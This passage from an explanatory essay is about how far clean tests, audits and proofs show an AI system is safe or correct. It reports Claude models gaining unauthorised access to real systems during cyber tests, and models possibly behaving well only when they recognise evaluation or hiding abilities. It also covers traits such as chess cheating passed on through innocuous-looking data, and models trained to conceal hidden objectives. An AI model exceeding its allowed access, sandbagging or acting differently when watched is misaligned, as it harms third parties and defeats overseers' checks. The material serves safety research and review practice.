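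A search that Anthropic made in 2026 shows how the first premise can fail. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

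Finding the four known incidents again tested the first premise only weakly. A search with only a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incident.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

A reviewer can permanently settle the answer to a single question, such as whether 221 is prime. A judgment that something is safe covers everything that could happen when people use it, but the reviewer has seen only a few of those uses.

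The contrast is weaker for programs, because a correct program also has to handle every valid input. But ordinary users mostly supply ordinary inputs, so a program that works in a few trials will usually work for them. An attacker looks for the one input that causes harm. Consider this line in the programming language C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));   /* reserve room for n integers */
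```

Each integer takes up four bytes. On a system that calculates sizes in 32 bits, values wrap around to zero after 2³² − 1. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, or just over a billion, then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves room for one integer and may then write a billion more over whatever is stored next to it. When *n* is a few thousand, the line works correctly, and a user could run it for years without seeing a problem.

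Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, searched for security flaws of this and other kinds in 3,500 programs by seven models. Their tool flagged 55.8% of the programs. For 1,055 of its findings, a theorem prover also supplied a specific value that would trigger the fault. They compared ways of detecting such flaws on a smaller set of 250 programs, which contained 90 proven flaws:

| Method | Proven flaws detected |
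|---|---|
| CodeQL, a standard security scanner | 0 of 90 |
| Five other scanners combined | 2 of 90 |
| The model that wrote the code, asked to review it | 70 of 89 |

Even the two detections were partly luck, because the scanner flagged a risky text-handling function in the same programs and did not detect the overflow. A clean CodeQL report therefore gave the user no information about flaws of this kind.

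Asking the models to write secure code lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models did much better as reviewers, but Blain and Noiseux gave them only flawed code to review. A model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, so the experiment doesn't show how far to trust a model's approval or objection.

The comparison also disadvantages the scanners. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection tool, and the set contains only the 90 flaws that this tool could prove, so it excludes any flaw that CodeQL detects but their tool misses. The proofs have limits too. For the line above, the prover shows that the multiplication can overflow in 32 bits, but not that an attacker could supply such a large *n*, and many computers now calculate sizes in 64 bits. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven selected flaws and succeeded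 with six. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### How much a clean record can show

If one clean output shows little, a reviewer can look at more of them. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs at a rate *p*, and each output is independent of the others. The probability that *n* outputs in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

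(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 outputs in a sample are harmless, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 harmless outputs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 outputs aren't enough to establish that.

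| Harmless outputs, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Harmful outputs per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the approximation is poor for small samples. The first row describes someone who sees one harmless output and concludes that the model is safe.

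The same arithmetic applies to correctness, but users can often tolerate a higher rate of wrong answers than of harmful ones. If a wrong answer only annoys the user for a minute, a 1% error rate may be acceptable, and 300 checked answers are enough to support it. That rate is far too high if a failure could let an attacker into a hospital's records. Under Walton's equiplausibility principle, reviewers should be cautious when only one of the possible mistakes is dangerous, and the table shows how much testing it could take before they can be less cautious.

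The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. If the reviewer detects only a share *d* of them, each output looks clean with probability 1 − *dp*, and the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). Kaufman and Murali's programmers caught 49% of faulty assertions. A reviewer of similar ability who saw 300 clean-looking outputs could conclude only that the failure rate is at most about 2%. If a scanner never detects a particular flaw, its clean results give no bound on how often that flaw occurs, however many there are.

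### When the bound stops holding

Even testers who catch every unsafe output can miss failures if the outputs they check differ from the ones people will get later. Three hundred answers to slightly different versions of one question are not 300 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate can also stop holding when the developer updates the model, when a company connects the model to its email, or when users write in a language the testers did not try. An attacker who searches for failures will find them more often than random sampling would.

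A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the testers had switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

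XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in testing, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is that training improved the models, and the other is that they were aware of being evaluated. If training is the reason, their good behaviour is evidence of how they will behave elsewhere, but if awareness is the reason, it is mainly evidence of how they behave in tests. Repeating the same kind of test can't settle this, because the models would behave well under either explanation. Testers would need a test that models can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the models. Reasoning traces may help, but models sometimes leave out what influenced them.

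Changed conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. The 21% failure rate (nine of 43 runs) is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where few people ask for hacking and the safeguards are on.

### Training data that looks harmless

Developers often screen training data by looking for harmful content. The absence of such content is evidence of safety only if the harm would be visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it might not be, by demonstrating what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

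1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training, although someone who read every list would have found only numbers.

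In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*. In Cloud and colleagues' theory, a shared starting point matters because the adjustments that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers then also tend to move it towards the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models.

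Transfer may not strictly require a shared base model, although sharing one made it much stronger in the following study. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models under many settings and counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

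Preferences for animals are harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues used number lists to transfer other traits. By adjusting one teacher's internal activity, they made it cheat at a chess game it could not win fairly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Another teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts, but never for prompts with male names or no names. A tester whose prompts contained no female names could have collected a million clean outputs, and the rule of three would have given a tiny bound that did not apply to prompts with female names.

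In both experiments, the student learned from the numbers and from the probabilities that the teacher gave to as many as 32 possible next tokens, so it received information that a person screening the text would not see. But ordinary text was enough in a third experiment, where training on answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained the whole student model instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained a whole model, but that model was very small. The effect can also depend on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same background instructions as in training,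 but in 13% when it had none. An influence this fragile may do less harm in practice, but a tester who used different instructions would miss most of it.

Other methods may detect signals that people cannot find by reading the data. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Part of the signal was therefore in the frequencies, which a statistical comparison could reveal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes that training made to the student, without seeing the data.

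Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers who train one model on another's outputs therefore have reason to ask which model produced the data and how that model behaves, as well as what the data contain.

### Auditing the model itself

Developers can also audit a model, which means investigating it for hidden behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it.

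That result suggests that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the internals and the training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which helped more.

The results of a larger successor study are less favourable to internal access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

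The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The tool needed no access to the audited model's internals.

Tools that used a model's internals, such as those that translate its internal activity into readable concepts, helped less. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, meant to push a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced useful evidence, the agent could ignore it, confuse it with noise or draw the wrong conclusion.

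The two studies may be compatible. The agent in *AuditBench* had no access to training data, and such access may have helped the human teams most. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the internal tools.

These success rates indicate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose 10% of models have one, and an audit detects 58% of these and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 35.5%, it lowers the chance only to 6.7%. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because real audits may raise false alarms, which *AuditBench* doesn't measure since every model in it had a hidden behaviour. Real hidden behaviours may also be harder to find than planted ones.

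### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relies partly on having looked and found nothing. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are very unlikely to have undiscovered, severe misalignment (aims or tendencies that their developers did not intend) that affects their behaviour generally. One reason it gives is Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

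METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which amounts to doubting the first premise of the argument from absence.

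The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed parts of it, but did neither.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm would hold even if the model had bad aims and hid them well. But the argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and testers may not be able to establish one. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but the tasks were not difficult enough to set a limit. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied. Failure on a test can also mislead if the model can hide its abilities, which the *Risk Report* acknowledges is possible.

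The argument may also hold only for a short time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months. She adds that good scores on companies' alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to do well on the tests themselves.

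### When good behaviour is enough

Good behaviour can be enough evidence for a user who hasn't examined the model's internals, if something else limits the harm and someone will notice when the behaviour changes.

Suppose a shop lets a model decide 1,000 refund requests a day. The payment system refuses any refund above $50, and an accountant reviews the total every evening. In 300 trial requests, the model granted no improper refunds. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 1%, so the expected loss is at most $500 a day. If the trial was misleading and the model starts approving every false claim, the shop can lose at most $50,000 before the accountant sees the total. The owner may reasonably accept that risk, and each day without a problem adds to the evidence.

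The payment system enforces the $50,000 limit whatever the model's aims are, so the shop doesn't have to prove that the failure rate is one in a million. The same reasoning supports releasing a model to a few users first and expanding only while nothing goes wrong.

The reply is weaker when a single failure can do lasting damage. An accountant can recover from a day of bad refunds, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* accordingly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Monitoring also relies on the argument from absence, since a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected a failure. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

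The limit can also fail. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so the barrier meant to contain any harm did not exist. Anyone who relies on a limit when accepting a model's good behaviour should therefore test that limit directly, for example by trying to put through a $51 refund.

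## Using critical questions to review an output

A reviewer can turn critical questions into a procedure with four steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "This change stops the website selling a seat twice" will do, but "this change looks good" is too vague to check.
2. Name the argument that supports the claim. It may rest on how the output looks, on a sign such as a passed test, or on somebody's word.
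3. Ask the standard questions for that form of argument.
4. Record each answer, and note whether it rests on evidence or only on a further assertion.

The last step matters because an answer can sound satisfactory without adding any evidence.

### A change that looks finished

Suppose a theatre's website sold seat 14C to two people who paid within the same second. An AI agent submits a pull request that adds two lines to the program:

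```python
def buy(seat_id, customer):
    seat = load(seat_id)
    if seat.owner is not None:    # added by the agent
        raise SeatTaken()         # added by the agent
    seat.owner = customer
    save(seat)                    # overwrites the stored record
```

The agent's summary reads: "Fixes double booking. A seat can no longer be sold twice. All 212 tests pass." One of these is a new test that sells a seat to Ann, then tries to sell the same seat to Ben, and passes if the program refuses the second sale.

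The reviewer has three arguments for accepting the change, and each has its own question.

| Argument | Question | Answer so far | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: it looks like a correct fix, so it is one. | Could it look correct for some other reason? | Yes, because models can write tidy code that doesn't work. | General knowledge about models |
| Testimony: the agent wrote that a seat can no longer be sold twice, so that is true. | Was the agent in a position to know? | Only as far as the tests show, because it checked nothing else. | The log of the agent's work |
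| Sign: the tests pass, so the fault is gone. | Could the tests pass with the fault still there? | Unknown | Nothing yet |

Only the question about the tests leads to a new check. The question about appearance gives the reviewer a reason to put less weight on the tidy code, and the question about testimony leads back to the tests.

The reviewer first runs the new test on the old program. The test fails because the old program sells Ben the seat, so it does detect one kind of double booking. But the customers in the bug report paid within the same second, while Ben's purchase in the test starts after Ann's has finished. So the reviewer writes another test, which pauses Ann's purchase just after the program has checked the seat, lets Ben buy it, and then resumes Ann's purchase. Both purchases succeed, because the program had already found the seat free for Ann and doesn't check again before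 saving.

The reviewer now has a rebutting defeater for the claim that a seat can no longer be sold twice. The change is still useful because it stops Ben from buying a seat that sold a minute ago but still appears free on his screen. A full fix would have the database check and sell the seat in a single step.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a template for recording doubts like this one in safety arguments. A card records who raised the doubt, how they found it, why it matters and which part of the system it affects. It also records how the team resolved the doubt, what risk remains and what should prompt the team to reopen it. They recommend keeping rejected doubts too, so that later reviewers can see why the team dismissed them. They have tried the template on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

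### Having a model ask the questions

The reviewer found the fault by noticing that the test and the bug report described different events. The reviewer might instead have got this doubt by asking a model. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. For the claim that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

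The study used two cases, one for a drone's battery and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. People had already listed 123 defeaters across the two cases. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the defeaters in each case, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 in total. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including having to dodge attacking birds, which does happen. Some of its other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, but the study doesn't count these, so it doesn't show how much sorting a reviewer would have to do.

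GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider depended on a 10 MHz signal being the right one to monitor. The human analysts had questioned this, but the model did not. The agent's test for the theatre relied on a similar assumption, that purchases arrive one at a time.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, propose that the answer to a good question must be able to make the argument less acceptable. They had two small models write 495 questions about passages from political debates, and judged 28% both relevant and valid. Some of the rejected questions could be asked of any argument, such as what assumptions it makes. The 28% is probably too low, because they could only validate questions about arguments that earlier researchers had marked in the text. Only a quarter of the valid questions matched one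 on Walton's lists. Another 16% asked what a term meant, which his lists never do, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the lists as complete.

The two models are now old, and later systems add a selection step. Favero and colleagues, who won a 2025 competition on this task, gave a model the templates for the argument's form, had it write candidate questions, and then had a model select the three best.

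However, people may disagree about which doubts are good ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of model-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the collider. The experts rated how well each defeater stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to do the rating, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84. But it learned from cases on which the experts had agreed, so it is little help in deciding which expert was right when they disagreed.

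### Having a model answer them

In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had a model answer the questions as well. The model planned its reasoning, then answered eight questions about the plan, such as whether its premises had support and whether its logical steps were valid. If at least seven answers were favourable, the model used the plan to write its reply; otherwise it started again. After five attempts the pass mark fell to five favourable answers, and after ten the model went ahead regardless.

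They tested five models on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o scoring the replies from 1 to 10. The method raised average scores by about 5% compared with ordinary prompting and with asking the model to think step by step. They also tried planning without the questions on two of the models. On average, planning alone produced 0.23 points of the 0.48-point gain, and adding the questions produced the other 0.25.

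The effect is small and was measured on few questions, and the scores came from an AI judge that was also one of the models under test. The method also relies on the model to assess its own reasoning. One of the eight critical questions is whether the conclusion is "plausible and reasonable", which a model could answer from the conclusion's appearance alone.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used separate judges and questions fitted to each argument. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without clear answers. The protocol has four phases:

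1. The model reasons about the dilemma, gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the form of argument and adapts its standard questions to the dilemma. It does this separately for the reasoning and for the justification.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the answers. They assess whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also score the defence as a whole.

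A defence failed if it received the lowest score on any of these criteria. This happened in 18.2% of the scored cases, but two models accounted for two-thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models' failure rates ranged from 1.0% (GPT-5.4) to 12.8%. The judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the rest. Failures were uncommon, so even two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time.

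Nearly all the failures were for insufficient grounds. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong ones, but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often. Models seldom contradicted themselves, and more often qualified a claim after a question challenged it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish an evasive qualification from a justified one. The judges may also have marked down hedged wording itself, in which case the score would partly reflect tone.

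Every model whose reasoning the researchers could score used one form of argument in its reasoning and another in its justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling by the one judge that classified the arguments. But if a model did decide for one reason and give a different one in its justification, questions about the justification would test an argument the model hadn't relied on.

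The dilemmas have no answer key, so the study can't show whether well-defended verdicts are better. Researchers could test this by running the protocol on code with known faults and comparing how often models successfully defend correct and faulty changes.

### When the answers are fluent too

The main objection to the procedure is that a model can answer critical questions as fluently as it wrote the output. In the moral dilemmas, every model almost always gave relevant answers.

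Suppose the theatre's reviewer had asked the agent whether its tests could pass with the fault still there. The agent might have replied, "No. The program checks the owner before every sale, so a second buyer always gets an error." This answer is clear and relevant, but it is wrong. It also adds no evidence, because it only restates what the code appears to do.

Despite this objection, a question helps when the reviewer can check its answer outside the text. According to the agent's answer, Ben will get an error even if his purchase overlaps with Ann's, and the reviewer can run that case. The result depends on the program, not on how well the agent argues. A general list of doubts doesn't give the reviewer a test like this. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, for example, two-sided explanations made people more cautious about correct answers as well as wrong ones.

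In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a format for recording an AI system's reasoning that uses this idea. Critical questions are a low-effort first screen, and a formal method settles the answer wherever one exists. Their example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise mathematics scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher.

The argument contains a claim about a correlation, a claim about a cause and a recommendation. Using the standard questions, the reviewer asks whether something else, such as family income, could explain both the music lessons and the maths scores, and whether people who are good at maths are more likely to take up music. Causal analysis then shows that the available data could not establish an effect, so the reviewer records the causal claim as undecided and lists evidence that would help, such as results from randomly assigned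 lessons. The reviewer rejects the recommendation as stated because it depends on the causal claim.

Chang and Chang have not tested whether TRACE improves anyone's decisions. They specify a benchmark and list results that would count against the design, but leave the experiments to future work. They also concede that the formal checks apply only to what is in the record, so a system that invents evidence could pass all of them. Someone still has to confirm that the evidence exists, as the theatre's reviewer did by running the tests.

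The reply is also weaker where no outside check is available. Chang and Chang note that most forms of argument have no formal counterpart, and in those cases a reviewer has to rely on the answers to the questions. For a moral dilemma, questioning can expose a contradiction or a false premise, but a model's answer can contain neither and still be wrong.

### Whether the questions help people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the full procedure lowers the error rates of people reviewing AI outputs, but there is some evidence about parts of it. According to Calvo Figueras and Agerri, Musi and colleagues found in 2023 that people became better at identifying fallacies after using a chatbot that taught them with critical questions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Buçinca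 and colleagues in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong followed wrong suggestions less often than people who only saw explanations.

In the closest test, Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

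People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference was statistically significant compared with people who considered a changed step, but not with people who had no extra task. The results are also hard to interpret, because an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that those who looked for assumptions were less likely to give accurate verdicts than those with no extra task.

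An error in the adjusted analysis may explain this. The analysis ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw accuracy figures and reverses the finding that people did worse on flawed drafts than on sound ones. That pattern would appear if the analysis had counted wrong verdicts as right ones. If so, the adjusted result would favour looking for assumptions, but someone would have to rerun the analysis to confirm this.

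Participants found considering a changed step more helpful, but the group that did so accepted flawed work most often. A team that wants to know whether critical questions improve its reviews should therefore plant faults and count how many its reviewers catch, because the reviewers could be wrong about whether the questions helped.

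## Tests and formal proofs as a replacement for inspection

Running a program shows what it does, which a reader would otherwise have to work out from the code. Tidy code and confident comments don't change the result. Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted half of the faulty assertions they read, although one run on the right input would have exposed any of them.

A wrong program can pass its tests because none of them uses an input on which it fails, or because a test's check is too loose to detect the failure. Passing is therefore only evidence that a program is correct, and that evidence is weaker the more often wrong programs also pass.

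Reading code can reveal things that running it does not, such as a case nobody has tested. Shen and colleagues cite research in which automatic reviewers that ran code and those that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together. Their own experiment can't separate the effects of reading and running code, because every model could do both. But the ability to run code was clearly not enough to make reviews reliable, since Opus 5.5 at high effort typically ran tests only twice per review and accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

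### Mutation testing

Programmers can measure how good a test is by planting faults and seeing whether the test notices. This is mutation testing. Take a function for bus fares, with a test on the third line:

```python
def fare(age):
    return 0 if age < 5 else 3            # under-fives travel free
assert fare(3) == 0 and fare(40) == 3     # the test
```

A tool makes a small change to the function, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the test again. The changed version, called a mutant, lets five-year-olds travel free. The test still passes because it doesn't cover age 5. Adding `fare(5) == 3` would make the test fail on the mutant.

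A more common measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The original test already had full coverage, since it produced both the free fare and the paid one. Coverage can identify code that the tests miss, but it doesn't measure whether they would detect a fault in the code they run.

Some mutants should survive. If ages are whole numbers, `age <= 4` means the same as `age < 5`, so a test that rejected the change would be wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which mutants are faulty.

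### What stronger tests found

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used these ideas to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' official fix and the tests they wrote for it. The method has five main steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests.
2. It loosens tests that depend on incidental details of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message.
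3. A program finds code related to the fix that the tests don't run, and GPT-5 writes tests for it.
4. GPT-5 writes mutants of the official fix that pass the original tests. A majority of three model judgements decides whether each mutant is equivalent to the official fix.
5. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

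The 30 highest-ranked coding agents at the end of 2025 produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

By these figures, passing the original tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct. If the stronger tests are right, the leading agent failed to resolve 37.8% of the issues, and the original tests passed its work on 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, a false acceptance rate of 44%. Every correct patch passes the original tests by definition here, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3.

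Most of the improvement came from the tests that GPT-5 wrote at the start, before any elaborate search for faults. Those tests exposed at least one bad patch on 190 issues. The coverage step added eight issues, and the mutants added another 53.

### Tests that demand too much

A stronger test can also reject patches that do everything the issue asked. One issue asked developers to change Django to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this conversion. They passed the original test, which tried only the password "secret", but failed the stronger tests, which also tried passwords stored as numbers. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but a developer might object that the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

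Yu and colleagues checked the tests for all 500 issues by hand and found that the tests for 53 of them still depended on details of the official fix. They repaired these tests. Leaving out the 53 issues lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total, so the repaired tests account for almost a quarter of the rejections.

Shen and colleagues' later check suggests that the problem is larger. Their sample included 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected.

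| What the check found | Patches |
|---|---|
| The test was broken, or checked a detail of the official fix that the issue did not specify | 8 |
| The issue may not require the behaviour tested | 32 |
| Unclear whether the issue requires it | 14 |
| The issue requires it | 6 |

If these proportions held for all the rejections, about 17% of passing patches would be wrong counting every row except the first, but only 2% counting just the last. This range is rough because the sample covers one project and an AI model made most of the classifications. A patch can also be wrong because it breaks something there was no reason to mention in the issue.

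The stronger tests also missed faults. Of the 30 sampled patches that had passed them, Shen and colleagues reclassified three as wrong after finding untested inputs that the official fix handled and the patches did not.

Yu and colleagues' method also needs an official fix, which a team reviewing a new change doesn't have. But the team can create mutants of the proposed change and check whether its tests fail on them.

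### Checking a proof

A test checks a program only on the inputs it includes, while a proof can cover every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in the language Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for all inputs.

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The following invented example contains two small programs, a statement about them and a proof:

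```lean
def compress   (data : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := data
def decompress (data : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := data

theorem round_trip (data : List UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data) = data :=   -- the statement
  rfl                                      -- the proof
```

The statement is that compressing any list of bytes and then decompressing it gives back the original list. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which is the claim that the two sides are identical once the definitions are written out.

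A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. It replaces `compress data` with its definition, `data`, and then does the same for `decompress data`. This leaves `data = data`, so it accepts the proof. A long proof may need millions of such steps, and the kernel checks that each one follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result by one of Lean's fixed rules. Whether it accepts a proof doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof or how convincing it looks.

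If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, given the definitions in the code. This is much stronger than a clean test record because it rules out any failure of the property the theorem states. By the rule of three, a failure rate of one in a million is still possible after three million harmless outputs.

### Proved, but not what anyone meant

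The two programs above return the data unchanged, and the theorem is still true because it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. A user who heard only that someone had proved the compressor correct would be badly misled. To add the missing requirement, somebody has to decide which files should get smaller, because no compressor that preserves all the data can shrink every file.

The theorem also guarantees little about safety. It covers only files that `compress` produced, but an attacker can give a decompressor any file, including a tiny one that expands until it fills the computer's memory. A separate theorem could rule that out, but someone would have to think to state it.

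Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao give the example of an AI that allows zero and so produces a formally certified proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily this could happen. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of the theorem that looks right at first glance is trivially false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

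A failed proof will often reveal a mistake that makes the statement false. Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove, such as the missing requirement about file size, are more dangerous.

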